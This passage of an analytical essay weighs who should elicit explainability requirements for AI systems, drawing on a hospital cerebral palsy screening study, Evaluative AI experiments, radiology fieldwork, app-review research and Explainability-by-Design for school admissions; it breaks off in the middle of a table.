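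Some of the researchers also had a stake in the result. Two of the four authors, Strümke and Adde, were also informants in the study. To limit bias, only Sporsem and Finserås collected and analysed the data, while Strümke and Adde helped with the writing. All four are affiliated with the hospital and NTNU, which may profit if the system reaches the market, as may Adde personally. *Towards early automated detection of cerebral palsy*, a June 2026 conference lecture by Adde, Finserås and colleagues, including Sporsem, presented the interface as providing explanations "on clinician's own terms". The hospital study discloses the dual roles and the financial interests, and neither makes its observations false, but a similar result from a hospital with no stake in the product would be much stronger evidence.

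### Evaluative requirements

The timeline's success gave Sporsem and colleagues the idea of an evaluative requirement, which is that users must be able to examine an AI output and compare it with their own judgement. The draft's term for much the same thing was "interrogative explanations". The new term makes it clearer that a system can meet such a requirement without explaining its inner workings.

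Under an explainability requirement, the application might have to identify the movement patterns that raised the risk score, and a tester would check whether clinicians understood those patterns. Under an evaluative requirement, it might have to let clinicians find and replay the moments with the highest predicted risk, and a tester would check whether they could use those moments to confirm or challenge the score. The timeline meets only the evaluative requirement.

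The clinicians' evaluation involved rewatching parts of the video and discussing them, which takes longer than accepting or rejecting a number. Sporsem and colleagues think the extra time is worthwhile where the stakes are high, but they warn that it may disappoint managers who bought AI to save time. They advise developers to raise this with stakeholders early.

The paper's discussion classes these requirements as non-functional, like explainability requirements, but its conclusion calls them "a distinct class of functional requirements". This matters because teams that work in short cycles often give non-functional requirements low priority. Such teams can easily postpone the general aim that clinicians can evaluate a score, but they can schedule a timeline with a replay button like any other piece of work.

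### Miller's case against recommendations

The idea of an evaluative requirement builds on the Evaluative AI framework. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces the framework with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies the answer, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

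Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster because it gives a recommendation and defends it. People then tend to either accept a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) or reject a correct one (under-reliance). Explanations have done little to prevent either mistake, partly because many people don't study them. Miller also thinks that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one option before they have considered others.

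A doctor who sees a symptom thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the most plausible. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. Conventional explainable AI gives the doctor a different problem, working out why the machine produced its output, while evaluative AI is meant to help with the diagnosis itself. In Miller's terms, the event to explain in evaluative AI is the patient's symptoms rather than the AI's diagnosis, and the hypotheses are medical conditions.

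Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three likely conditions out of seven possible ones and leaves the choice to the doctor. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine another condition in the same way. A conventional explanation would usually give only the reasons for the machine's own choice and against the alternatives.

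Miller recommends this approach for infrequent, fairly important decisions where a person is accountable and has time to think. Screening infants fits that description. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than following advice.

### How well the hospital tool fits the framework

The hospital tool resembles Prudence in one respect: the clinicians used it to test their own judgement. In other respects it is closer to Bluster. It gives a single score without setting out evidence for and against competing diagnoses, so the clinicians had to find the evidence in the video themselves. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that matches Prudence more closely, displaying positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses.

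The order of events may have contributed as much as the timeline. The clinicians had to reach a decision before they saw the score, and researchers use this order deliberately, under the name cognitive forcing, to reduce over-reliance. Miller considers it an improvement, but still a form of Bluster, who merely pauses before giving an opinion. At the hospital, the order was a condition for testing an unapproved tool. If a commercial version displayed the score first, clinicians might use the same timeline to look for signs that confirmed the score. A requirement based on this study should therefore specify when the score appears as well as what the timeline shows.

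Experiments on Evaluative AI have given mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. To measure how strongly a feature x, such as a house's age, supports a hypothesis h, such as a low price, they used a quantity called the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

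If a feature is four times as common among low-priced houses as among the others, the fraction is 4 and its logarithm is positive, so the feature supports a low price. A negative value counts against a low price, and zero means the feature makes no difference.

Participants saw one of three displays for each of 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them. In the table, over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong predictions that participants matched, and under-reliance is the share of its correct predictions that they did not match. The Brier score measures the error in participants' stated probabilities, so lower is better.

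| What participants saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 0.29 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The evidence only, with the prediction hidden | 0.30 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| The evidence for every price class, with the prediction hidden | 0.27 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Evidence for every option reduced over-reliance by about 20 percentage points and took no extra time, but it increased under-reliance somewhat. The Brier score improved only slightly. Bad evidence could still mislead people. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price class, and all the participants chose it.

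*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Those who could press two buttons to see evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without any AI, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Only 57 of the 91 people with the buttons opened both kinds of evidence every time. The group with the buttons also mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics when describing how they had decided, which suggests that some had left part of the thinking to the AI.

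Both experiments used laypeople, whereas Miller designed Evaluative AI for decisions that usually call for expertise. The hospital clinicians had years of training and were accountable for the result, so they had more reason to look closely. But Kornowicz's result suggests that a team can't assume users will use the means of evaluation it gives them. The framework is also still being developed. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing it formally on computational argumentation, which represents arguments and the conflicts between them in a form that a computer can process. For now, Evaluative AI gives Sporsem and colleagues a plausible explanation of why the timeline worked, but little independent evidence that the timeline would work elsewhere.

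### Why radiologists used one set of marks and ignored another

The draft cites a study of American radiologists in support. It says they used an AI system's output when they could explore it, for instance by seeing which parts of an image the model had focused on. The study supports the timeline less than this description suggests. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months in three departments of a large teaching hospital that they call Urbanside. They observed more than 1,000 diagnoses, and in all three departments the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's output.

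In the lung department, the AI circled spots on a CT scan that might be cancerous nodules. It gave no reasons, and its results usually differed from the radiologist's. The radiologists responded by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring slices, adjusting the contrast and checking older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this AI interrogation, the work experts do to relate the AI's claim to what they know. The radiologists often changed their diagnosis as a result, and when they overruled the AI, they did so with more confidence.

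The breast cancer tool also marked places on an image without giving reasons, and it too usually disagreed with the radiologists. They glanced at the marks and mostly ignored them. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. In the third department, which estimated the age of children's bones, the AI entered a single figure in the report. Radiologists there were troubled when the figure differed from their own estimate, but they did not investigate it either.

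Showing experts where to look is therefore not enough, even when they decide first. Time was part of the difference, since the breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each case. Lebovitz and colleagues also point to the images, because a CT scan can be explored in more ways than a mammogram. Their descriptions suggest another reason. The lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and a circle on the scan helps with that. The breast radiologists found it hardest to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and a mark that only shows where to look does not help them decide.

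A development team that had observed only the lung department might have written an evaluative requirement for marks on the image and confidently applied it to the breast department. Sporsem and colleagues advise against this because how experts evaluate an output depends on their work. They recommend a local study before anyone reuses a requirement in another field. Judging by Urbanside, even two departments of one hospital can differ too much to share a requirement.

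Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the marks, because they lacked information about what happened to the patients later. An elicitor who counted only how often people used the AI would have rated the lung department a success and the breast department a failure without knowing which patients had fared better.

### From "it fell to them" to "it should fall to them"

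According to the draft, the clinicians began to think about what they needed explained only after they had used the application. The software team was in charge of the application at that time, so finding out became its job. The draft leaves open whether such teams will "bear the main responsibility for explainability requirements", which would make this work part of software engineering.

In the final version, Sporsem and colleagues assign explainability and evaluative requirements to developers instead of asking a question. They want the work to start early, because users may reject a technically sound system that doesn't meet these requirements. The new evidence came from more infants, but from the same hospital and team. It strengthens the case that the team's method worked there, but it can't show that developers are better placed than others to identify the requirements, because nobody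 else tried to do so.

Moving from what happened to what should happen requires another premise, most plausibly that the work should go to whoever is present when the needs appear and can change the system. There are good reasons to accept this premise. Hanne's question was ambiguous, and a separate analyst might have passed it on as a written request for the model's reasoning. The team could instead try out its own interpretation on the next infant. One developer said that each new part of the application made the clinicians reconsider what they needed explained. Someone who only collected requirements would have missed most of these reconsiderations. And if requirements don't transfer well between workplaces, somebody has to repeat the process each time users encounter a new system.

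The premise supports developers only where they are present and in control, and at St. Olavs that depended on unusual circumstances. The university and the hospital had worked together for years, research money paid for the project, and the head of the clinic let the team in. As Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge, observing people in a hospital takes time, ethical care and a good deal of trust. A company selling the same tool to 50 hospitals might accept responsibility for elicitation and still be unable to observe people there.

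The team was also unusually well staffed for its size. According to the draft, its work would have been impossible if the two AI specialists had not stayed on after the model was finished. The case therefore doesn't show that ordinary development teams have the necessary skills. Even this team put considerable effort into XAI methods before the clinicians' reactions led it to the timeline. The study gives developers a reason to find out what users need rather than assume they already know.

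The advice to start early conflicts somewhat with the finding that needs emerge as people use a system. A team can partly resolve this by giving users a prototype as soon as possible, but mock-ups did not work at the hospital. Sporsem and colleagues do not say whether a prototype has to contain a fully trained model. If it does, the team can start finding out what users need only after the people who trained the model have made most of their decisions. The hospital team was fortunate that the model could score short stretches of video. If it had produced only one score for the whole video, the software developers would have had to change the model, or ask its makers to change it, to build the timeline.

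A more serious objection concerns the team's incentives. According to the draft, the developers had to supply explanations "to secure user acceptance of the system", and the product owner hoped to sell it. Such a team has good reason to keep looking until it finds a feature that makes users trust the system, but less reason to ask whether they then trust it too much. The timeline did make users trust the system, but the study did not test whether they trusted it too much. Developers may still be the people best able to find out which explanations users need, but their incentives are a reason for someone with no interest in the sale to check which needs they record and how they decide that an explanation has worked.

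The premise gives the job to whoever is in charge when needs appear, so it also leads to a different answer in workplaces where that isn't a development team. Urbanside had bought its lung and breast tools from vendors, as additions to its imaging systems, several years before Lebovitz and colleagues arrived. Its radiologists still had questions about the tools, and one was still asking how the lung tool could know "that this is a nodule, but this isn't".

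## The view that the work belongs to teams that run the system after release

In organisations that use finished software, questions like those at Urbanside usually go to a help desk or to the staff who keep the system running. A third view therefore gives these post-deployment teams the job of finding out what needs explaining. On this view, most of this work happens after release, when people are using the product for their own purposes.

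### Needs that appear only in use

In an interview or a prototype session, developers choose what people see and when. After release, users encounter whatever the system does in their own circumstances, and some write about it unprompted. Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, looked for such remarks in the Apple and Google app stores. A user of a credit-reporting app whose score rose by ten points and then fell by seven wrote, "This doesn't make sense." A user of a patient portal asked why patients needed the app for information "we used to get by phone from the doctor". A development team could have anticipated the question about the score, but people whose job is to build an app are less likely to ask why it is needed.

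Updates raise new questions even among people who understood the old version. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025. They used language models to sort the posts by theme, then compared posts from before and after each new model's release. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise of any theme. Users repeatedly asked why they couldn't use the voice and camera features from the launch demonstration. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, and people reported that their writing and coding routines no longer worked.

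Many of these posts express complaints rather than a need for explanation, and Reddit's users are probably more technical than most. OpenAI could also have foreseen some of the questions, since it knew which features were not ready. It would have been harder to predict that some users would miss GPT-4o as a companion.

Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues (2025), in *From App Features to Explanation Needs*, studied 4,495 app reviews to see whether facts a company already has about its app could predict users' needs for explanation. No combination of these facts reliably predicted whether a review would contain such a need, so they advise companies to collect feedback directly. An app's price had no clear connection with whether reviewers needed an explanation. Its version number had a moderate one (0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1), which fits the idea that updates raise questions, although a version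 number also partly identifies the app.

Users can have new questions about an AI system even when nobody has updated it. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months and reports that their behaviour changed with the conditions around them, although the models and their decision thresholds stayed the same. A clinician who notices that this year's scores look different from last year's has a question that could not have come up in a prototype session.

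### From a review to an answer at Graphmasters

In *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews*, Obaidi, Deters and colleagues (2025) tested how a company could collect such questions and pass them on. They gathered 2,366 reviews of navigation apps made by Graphmasters, a Hanover company, for drivers, couriers, lorries and buses. They first had to find the explanation needs in these reviews.

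They began with a filter, a long list of words and phrases that often signal a need, which flagged 548 items. Two requirements engineers then checked the reviews, including those the filter did not flag, and found 158 needs in 148 reviews. The filter caught 131 of these needs (a recall of 0.83), but it also wrongly flagged about three items for each need it caught (a precision of 0.24). A company that relied on the filter could skip more than three quarters of its reviews, but would miss 27 needs.

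The engineers next sorted the needs by type, using an extended version of the classification by Droste and colleagues. The type was meant to indicate which team in the company would know the answer. To link types to teams, the researchers asked four experienced support staff which team was responsible for each need. For each type, they then ranked the teams named in at least a quarter of the answers. The table shows four of these ranked lists, with each team's share of the answers.

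| Type of need | First team | Second team | Third team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences of an action | Mobile, 88% | none | none |
| User interface | UI/UX, 55% | Mobile, 36% | none |
| Algorithms | Routing, 42% | Support, 28% | none |
| Business | Business, 28% | Support, 28% | Mobile, 28% |

The last step was to find an explanation for each need. A script searched the company's support articles, and if none fitted, the researchers looked through the company's earlier replies in the Google store. Articles covered 17 needs and earlier replies another 126, so Graphmasters had to write only 15 new answers. A support employee then went through the list and counted 139 of the 158 needs as resolved. The others were too vague, like a remark about "weird lines" on the map, or had nothing to do with the company's apps.

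A reply in an app store helps the person who asked, but it doesn't produce a requirement, and other users will be confused by the same thing in the app. The researchers wanted the responsible team to decide whether the app itself should give the explanation, but did not follow up on those decisions.

### Disagreement about which team is responsible

Obaidi and colleagues report that, in 79.2% of cases, the ranked lists included the team that the support staff had named, and that this team came first in 52.5%. The researchers appear to have scored the lists against the same answers they had used to build them, because 52.5% is exactly the top team's share of answers averaged over 12 types of need. The percentages therefore show how much the answers clustered on a few teams, and they may overstate how well the lists would route new reviews. The list for business questions includes the named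 team more than 80% of the time, but it gives no reason to ask one team before another.

The four employees also often disagreed with one another. The researchers measured their agreement with kappa, a chance-corrected score like the one Burgath and colleagues used (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Burgath and colleagues estimated chance by treating all labels as equally likely, while the more common version, Cohen's kappa, accounts for how often each person uses each label. If two employees name the same team for half the reviews, but both choose the support team so often that they would match on 40% by chance, their Cohen's kappa is (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

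All four employees judged one set of 25 reviews, and their agreement was 0.307 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to kappa for more than two people. On two further sets of 25, one pair had a kappa of 0.558 and the other 0.146. By the usual convention, these values range from slight to moderate agreement. Only one employee judged each of the other 83 needs, so agreement on those could not be measured.

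Part of the disagreement came from two ways of understanding the question. The researchers had asked which team would originally know the answer, but many participants named the support team because it replies to users in practice, even though it may have to get the explanation from someone else.

The study involved only four people at one company, but it weakens the case for leaving specification to support staff. They may hear a question first without knowing who can answer it. When classifying needs in the interviews, they chose the same detailed type as the engineers only about 40% of the time, and some found the number of types overwhelming. Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked whether the assigned teams were best able to resolve the needs.

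### What reviews contain

Few reviews express a need for explanation. Unterbusch and colleagues, who counted only explicit needs, found them in 285 of 5,564 reviews, or about 5%. The share ranged from none of 100 reviews of a fitness app to 15 of 100 for McDonald's. When Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues checked 495 recent reviews of ten other apps, they found 44 explicit needs and another 22 that users had only implied, which together make 13%. *What Users Value and Critique* (2025) lists limits in the AI's explanations and understanding among the negative topics in reviews of AI apps.

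An explanation would not always have solved the user's problem. In almost half of the cases that Unterbusch and colleagues found, the user's main concern was something else, such as a fault or an unwelcome change. One reviewer who felt that an app kept getting worse asked, "Why do you do this?" An honest answer could still have left that user dissatisfied. A support team that passes on every such question as an explainability requirement will ask developers to explain things they should fix.

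People also find it hard to agree on which reviews contain a need. Two annotators labelled each of 485 reviews for Unterbusch and colleagues, and they agreed on 95% of them. But because needs are rare, two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree about 90% of the time by chance:

κ = (0.951 − 0.902) / (1 − 0.902) ≈ 0.50.

The researchers attribute the low value to a known weakness of kappa when one label dominates, and they prefer another measure, which gives 0.945. That is reasonable for the labels as a whole, but the low kappa suggests that the needs themselves are hard to identify. At least one annotator saw a need in 37 of the reviews, but both saw one in only 13.

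A single label may not be enough to describe an explanation need that analysts have found. Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026), in *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, give the example "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?" This question concerns an update, a removed feature and a particular part of the system. They therefore give each need four labels. Two raters tried the first version of this scheme on 104 reviews.

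| Label | What it records | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time aspect | whether the need concerns an update or future plans | 97.1% | 0.91 |
| Unexpected behaviour | whether the app became slow, lost data or gave a wrong result | 77.9% | 0.61 |
| Software feature | whether the user wants a feature, noticed a change to one or is confused by one | 64.4% | 0.47 |
| System aspect | the subject, such as login, advertisements or price | 62.5% | 0.58 |

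The raters agreed on all four labels for only 35 of the 104 reviews. They had the least trouble with the time label, which would let a support team pull out the questions that followed its latest update. The researchers revised the scheme, and three new raters applied it to a separate set of reviews. The new raters still found it hard to agree on whether a feature had confused the user (a kappa of 0.41), although this was one of the most common labels.

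The researchers had developed the scheme on 4,495 reviews, of which 2,185 contained a need for explanation. The creator of the dataset had selected the reviews from 90,000 with rules meant to capture enough examples of each kind, so the share with a need, almost half, is not an estimate of how common needs are. Of the 2,185 reviews, 786 contained more than one need, and one contained eight. Obaidi and colleagues leave open whether sorting needs in this way leads to better software.

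Deciding whether a user has an explanation need also takes judgement. Under the scheme's rules, "Please move Settings back" expresses only a preference, but a user who writes that they can't tell where Settings went after a redesign is missing knowledge and so has an explanation need.

### Generating requirements from reviews

If software could turn reviews into requirements, support staff would need less training to do this work. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues tested the idea in *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025), using ChatGPT 3.5 and 58 reviews of the music app Spotify. The model first summarised each review and removed emotional remarks. It then turned the summary into a requirement beginning "The system must explain", and used the requirement to write a short explanation for the app to display. Four requirements engineers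 at a manufacturer of industrial automation wrote their own requirements and explanations for the same reviews.

Eight other engineers from the company then compared the requirements without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the human requirements 296 times and ChatGPT's 168 times, mainly because they found the human ones more relevant and correct. Fourteen app users compared the explanations and were more evenly split. They chose the human explanations 447 times and ChatGPT's 365 times.

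The tool cut the time the engineers took to write requirements by 44% to 53%. All eight were confident or very confident in the requirements they produced with it. This is slightly worrying because, in the blind comparison, they had tended to prefer requirements written without it. The researchers conclude that people still have to check the output.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, so these votes are weak evidence of how well current models would do. But two problems would remain even with a better model. None of the engineers had helped to build Spotify, which limited how well they could judge whether an explanation described what the app really does. Nobody asked the reviewers what they had meant, either. The hospital's developers could check with Hanne that they had understood her question, and a support employee can do the same by replying to a reviewer, but a program that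 converts old reviews into requirements has no way to confirm what the reviewers meant.

### People who leave no feedback, and feedback that comes too late

Someone who gives up on an app may never review it, and Unterbusch and colleagues point out that people with little technical skill may be less likely to post reviews. Usage data could fill part of this gap. *Identifying Explanation Needs* derives 17 behavioural signs that a program could record, such as moving back and forth between screens, from 66 people's accounts of what they did when software left them needing an explanation. One wrong password may be a typing mistake, for example, but several in a row suggest that the user needs help.

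A post-deployment team could look for these signs in the records of people who never complain. This would show where they got stuck, but the team would still have to find out what they had failed to understand. The list is based on people's memories of their own behaviour, so a team should test it against recordings before relying on it.

Usage data do not cover affected people who never use the system, such as patients whose doctor uses an AI program to write up their visit. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on such programs, suggests adding a few brief questions to the feedback that clinics already collect from patients. The answers can reveal what patients need explained only if patients know that the doctor used AI.

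The delay in waiting for users' feedback is harder to remedy. One Graphmasters user who wanted to know why the app sometimes vibrated could safely wait for an answer, but a clinician who misreads a risk score may make a wrong decision about an infant before anyone reports that the score was confusing. An organisation can reduce this danger by introducing a system gradually. At St. Olavs, clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, so their questions came up before the tool could affect care. But this happened before release, with the development team present, so it supports having developers find out early what users need explained, rather than waiting for feedback.

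Discovering a need late matters less when the need is easy to meet. At Graphmasters, existing articles and replies answered 143 of the 158 needs, and writing a new reply takes little work. But if users need something the model cannot compute, the company may have to change the model. Post-deployment teams can therefore do this work most easily where mistakes are harmless and a few sentences can clear up confusion.

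### Hospitals and banks

Some hospitals collect comments on their internal software that resemble app-store reviews. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, the patient record system displays alerts, such as a reminder to order a flu vaccine, and clinicians can leave a comment when they override one. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, counted 85,886 comments in a year. They had both GPT-4 and two physicians summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the physicians' and about equally clear and accurate.

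Such comments can expose faults. In earlier research that Liu and colleagues describe, clinicians often rejected an alert recommending insulin because the patient was already taking it. The researchers found that an error in the alert's logic had caused it to miss some earlier doses.

But clinicians use comments such as "patient declined" and "out of season" to explain their own decisions, not to ask the system for an explanation. To learn which explanations clinicians need, a hospital would have to invite questions as well as reasons for overriding an alert. It might receive few questions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports only 98 written comments from the 1,243 times an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease appeared.

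Hospitals also differ in whether they have anyone to do this work. In a national sample of US hospitals, 58.1% monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used improvised methods. One physician described checking later whether a tool still performed as well as its published results. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants said they did not yet monitor their AI, often because they were still validating it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence about monitoring in live use, and the strongest evidence came from a few studies.

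The monitoring in these accounts mostly concerns accuracy. A team that compares predictions with diagnoses can discover that a model has become less reliable, but not whether clinicians understand the scores. Some monitoring data could help the team decide where to ask. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, for instance, proposes tracking how often physicians override an algorithm as part of the monitoring that the law requires. A sudden rise in overrides would give the team a reason to talk to the physicians. The radiology study also recommends encouraging users to share discrepancies and feedback, which could reveal their questions without a separate survey.

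For banks, the nearest evidence comes from the finance apps that Unterbusch and colleagues examined. In 210 reviews of the credit-reporting app Experian, they found ten explanation needs, five of them in the category that includes questions about how a program arrived at its output. Customers who can see a score in an app sometimes ask about it in public. A bank that scores loan applications internally will get no such reviews, because applicants never open the scoring program. They are more likely to ask branch staff, call centres and complaints departments, so the bank would first have to record the questions people ask there.

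## The view that several parties should share the specification

On a fourth view, several parties should share the work of finding out what needs explaining and writing it down, because they know different things. A bank's call-centre staff, for example, may be the first to hear a rejected loan applicant's question, but they may need the bank's lawyers to tell them what the law entitles the applicant to hear and its engineers to tell them which data the scoring program used.

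Some researchers who hold this view want legal and domain experts to derive the requirements from rules and business needs before anyone builds the explanations. Others want developers, users and specialists to work out the requirements together over successive versions.

### Deriving requirements from rules

Explainability-by-Design is a method of the first kind. Its developers worked with a credit reference agency and a local education authority. *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) describes how to find the requirements. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn them into software.

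One of their two scenarios concerns school places. Over a million parents in the UK apply for one each year, and local authorities use partly automated systems to match parents' preferences with each school's criteria. The authority then tells parents which school their child will attend but says little about why, so many disappointed parents call to ask.

The method has three phases, each led by a different person. In requirement analysis, a legal engineer works out which explanations the authority owes to whom. This is a new role between the compliance team, which knows the rules, and the engineering team. Huynh and colleagues would also accept a manager, a policymaker or a sociologist, depending on why the explanation is needed. For school places, the legal engineer starts from the School Admissions Code, which requires admission authorities in England to give parents the reasons for refusing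 a place. The legal engineer records the minimum information each explanation must contain and writes an example, which might read, "We could not offer Maya a place at Oak School because all 60 places went to children who live closer."

Tsakalakis and colleagues describe each explanation along nine dimensions. For the refusal letter, they come out roughly as follows.

| Dimension | What it records | Refusal letter |
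|---|---|---|
| Source | law, official guidance or internal policy | the School Admissions Code |
| Criticality | mandatory or recommended | mandatory |
| Intended recipient | who receives the explanation | the parent |
| Trigger | the event that sets it off | the refusal |
| Timing | before or after the event it explains | after |
| Autonomy | sent unasked or on request | sent unasked |
| Scope | one case or every case | this child's case |
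| Content | minimum information, sensitivity and who may see it | the reasons, including personal data |
| Goal | what the recipient should understand or be able to do | understand the refusal and be able to challenge it |

Filling in the table takes judgement, because laws are often general. For example, a rule to tell people about the logic of a decision might become a requirement to tell them whether a particular piece of data contributed to it. Whoever translates the rule largely decides how much people will learn. The legal engineer can also add explanations that no law requires. For instance, an authority might want to tell parents that a child who accepts a second-choice school stays on the waiting list for the first.

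In technical design, a data engineer enables the software to produce such sentences. The engineer first designs an audit trail of the data, people and steps behind each decision. For Maya's letter, it would have to include the number of places and how far each child lives from the school. The engineer then writes a query that traces back from the decision to those items, and a sentence plan with fixed wording and gaps for the query's results. The same plan can address a parent or, with a few words changed, help staff answer the parent's call. Finally, the engineer loads these parts into a separate program that runs alongside the admissions system and supplies it with explanations on request.

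In validation, people with a stake in the application judge whether the explanations suit their readers and achieve their purpose.

Huynh and colleagues chose fixed sentence plans over generative AI because explanations required by law must be precise and not misleading. Their audit trail records what happens around a model but not how the model works inside, although they say that techniques such as SHAP or LIME could fill that gap. The gap matters little for school places, which are decided mostly by published criteria. At the hospital, Hanne could have learned from an audit trail alone which video the model had scored, but not which moments raised the risk.

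### What the school pilot tested

The school scenario had four explanation requirements, which needed 12 sentences. The engineers spent an estimated 3.2 working days of 7.5 hours on them, or two hours per sentence. The other scenario, a credit card application, needed 34 sentences at about 6.5 hours each, but that figure includes part of the work on the reusable software.

These estimates cover only the technical phase, not the legal engineer's analysis, the validation or the work of connecting the program to a real admissions system. Three of the paper's authors did the engineering, so a team new to the method would probably take longer. They also worked with simulated decisions, because their partners could not share personal data. The pilot therefore shows that engineers can build explanations with little effort once somebody has specified them, but it gives little evidence of how much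 work the specification takes or how good it is.

There is less evidence about the quality of the explanations. Eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team gave feedback, and Huynh and colleagues describe them as "overwhelmingly positive" about how useful the explanations were. They report no feedback from parents or card applicants. Admissions staff can judge whether a letter is accurate and might save them phone calls, but they already know how the system works, so they are poor judges of whether a parent would understand the letter.

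The organisations also had their own interests. Some saw explanations as a way to automate their transparency duties, and they had to weigh openness against protecting trade secrets. Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge that what people need can conflict with what the organisation wants.

Still, starting from rules has an advantage for affected people. Parents never operate the admissions system, so a team can't watch them use it or collect their reviews. The Code entitles them to reasons whether or not anyone has interviewed them. But a legal engineer who works only from rules will miss needs that the drafters did not foresee. It is hard to think of a rule that would have led to the hospital's timeline, for example. For schools, the calls that follow admissions decisions would be an obvious place to look for further needs.

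### Working out requirements together

The engineers on the two scenarios had to revise their work even though the requirements had been written in advance. Sometimes a sentence needed data that the query did not retrieve or the audit trail had never recorded. Huynh and colleagues counted 13 such revisions, seven of which involved two engineers, and concluded that close collaboration was probably essential. Tsakalakis and colleagues also refined the explanations over several rounds with their partners.

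The second form of the shared view makes such revision part of elicitation, as the hospital team did when it changed the application between infants. Supporters of this view would add more kinds of expertise to the team. *Transparency and explainability of AI systems* (2023) proposes a model and a template for explainability requirements, and the researchers tried out their ideas with practitioners at the company Solita. A blog post about the paper, *Transparency and explainability of AI…*, lists using multidisciplinary teams among its main lessons.

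An earlier stage of that research suggests why a mixed team might help. In *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*, Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2022) analysed the AI ethics guidelines of 16 organisations, most of them Finnish. Thirteen treated explainability as part of transparency, but for different audiences. Seven wanted to explain their AI to customers and four to users, and some of these also mentioned employees, partners or developers. They also differed on when explanations were needed, from using a system to building, testing or auditing it. A user can describe what is confusing on the screen but is unlikely to think of what an auditor will need two years later. Someone who knows audits can raise that need while the team can still change what the system records.

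Only two of the 16 organisations addressed who or what should do the explaining. The researchers also warn that an organisation's guidelines may not reflect what it does, so the study is better evidence of the variety of needs than of how teams meet them.

Adding one user to the team isn't enough to establish what users need. Sporsem and colleagues cite research in agriculture showing that the amount of detail people needed varied with their age, experience of technology and confidence with digital systems. A team whose only farmer is a keen programmer could easily specify explanations that suit few other farmers.

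Plenty of advice exists on how to organise the work. *Candidate Solutions for Defining Explainability Requirements* (2024), a literature review by Balasubramaniam and colleagues, identified 30 practices that support the development of explainable AI systems, alongside broader frameworks and models. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022) recommends six core activities, based on published research and interviews. But the literature review found that researchers had not evaluated most of the proposed solutions in real projects, so a team that adopts an unevaluated one is relying on its designers' reasoning.

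Industry research has begun to fill the gap. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study that draws on the manufacturer Daimler Truck, eight practitioners applied established requirements methods to a realistic case. The researchers call their findings preliminary and say the literature still lacks a full account of how teams handle explainability requirements from start to finish. That gap matters more for the shared view than for the others, because its success depends on how well the parties' contributions fit together.

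### People whom projects usually leave out

A team that wants to include everyone must first identify them. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, argue that research has concentrated on developers and end users and neglected others, such as legal teams and product managers. They interviewed 71 people at ten private organisations, all of whom developed or used large language models. They asked about people's daily work and concerns before asking about explainability, so that people could describe their needs without using that term.

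| Role | Information needed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, AI researchers and quality assessors | design decisions, the model's confidence in an output | choosing a model, finding faults, spotting possible harms |
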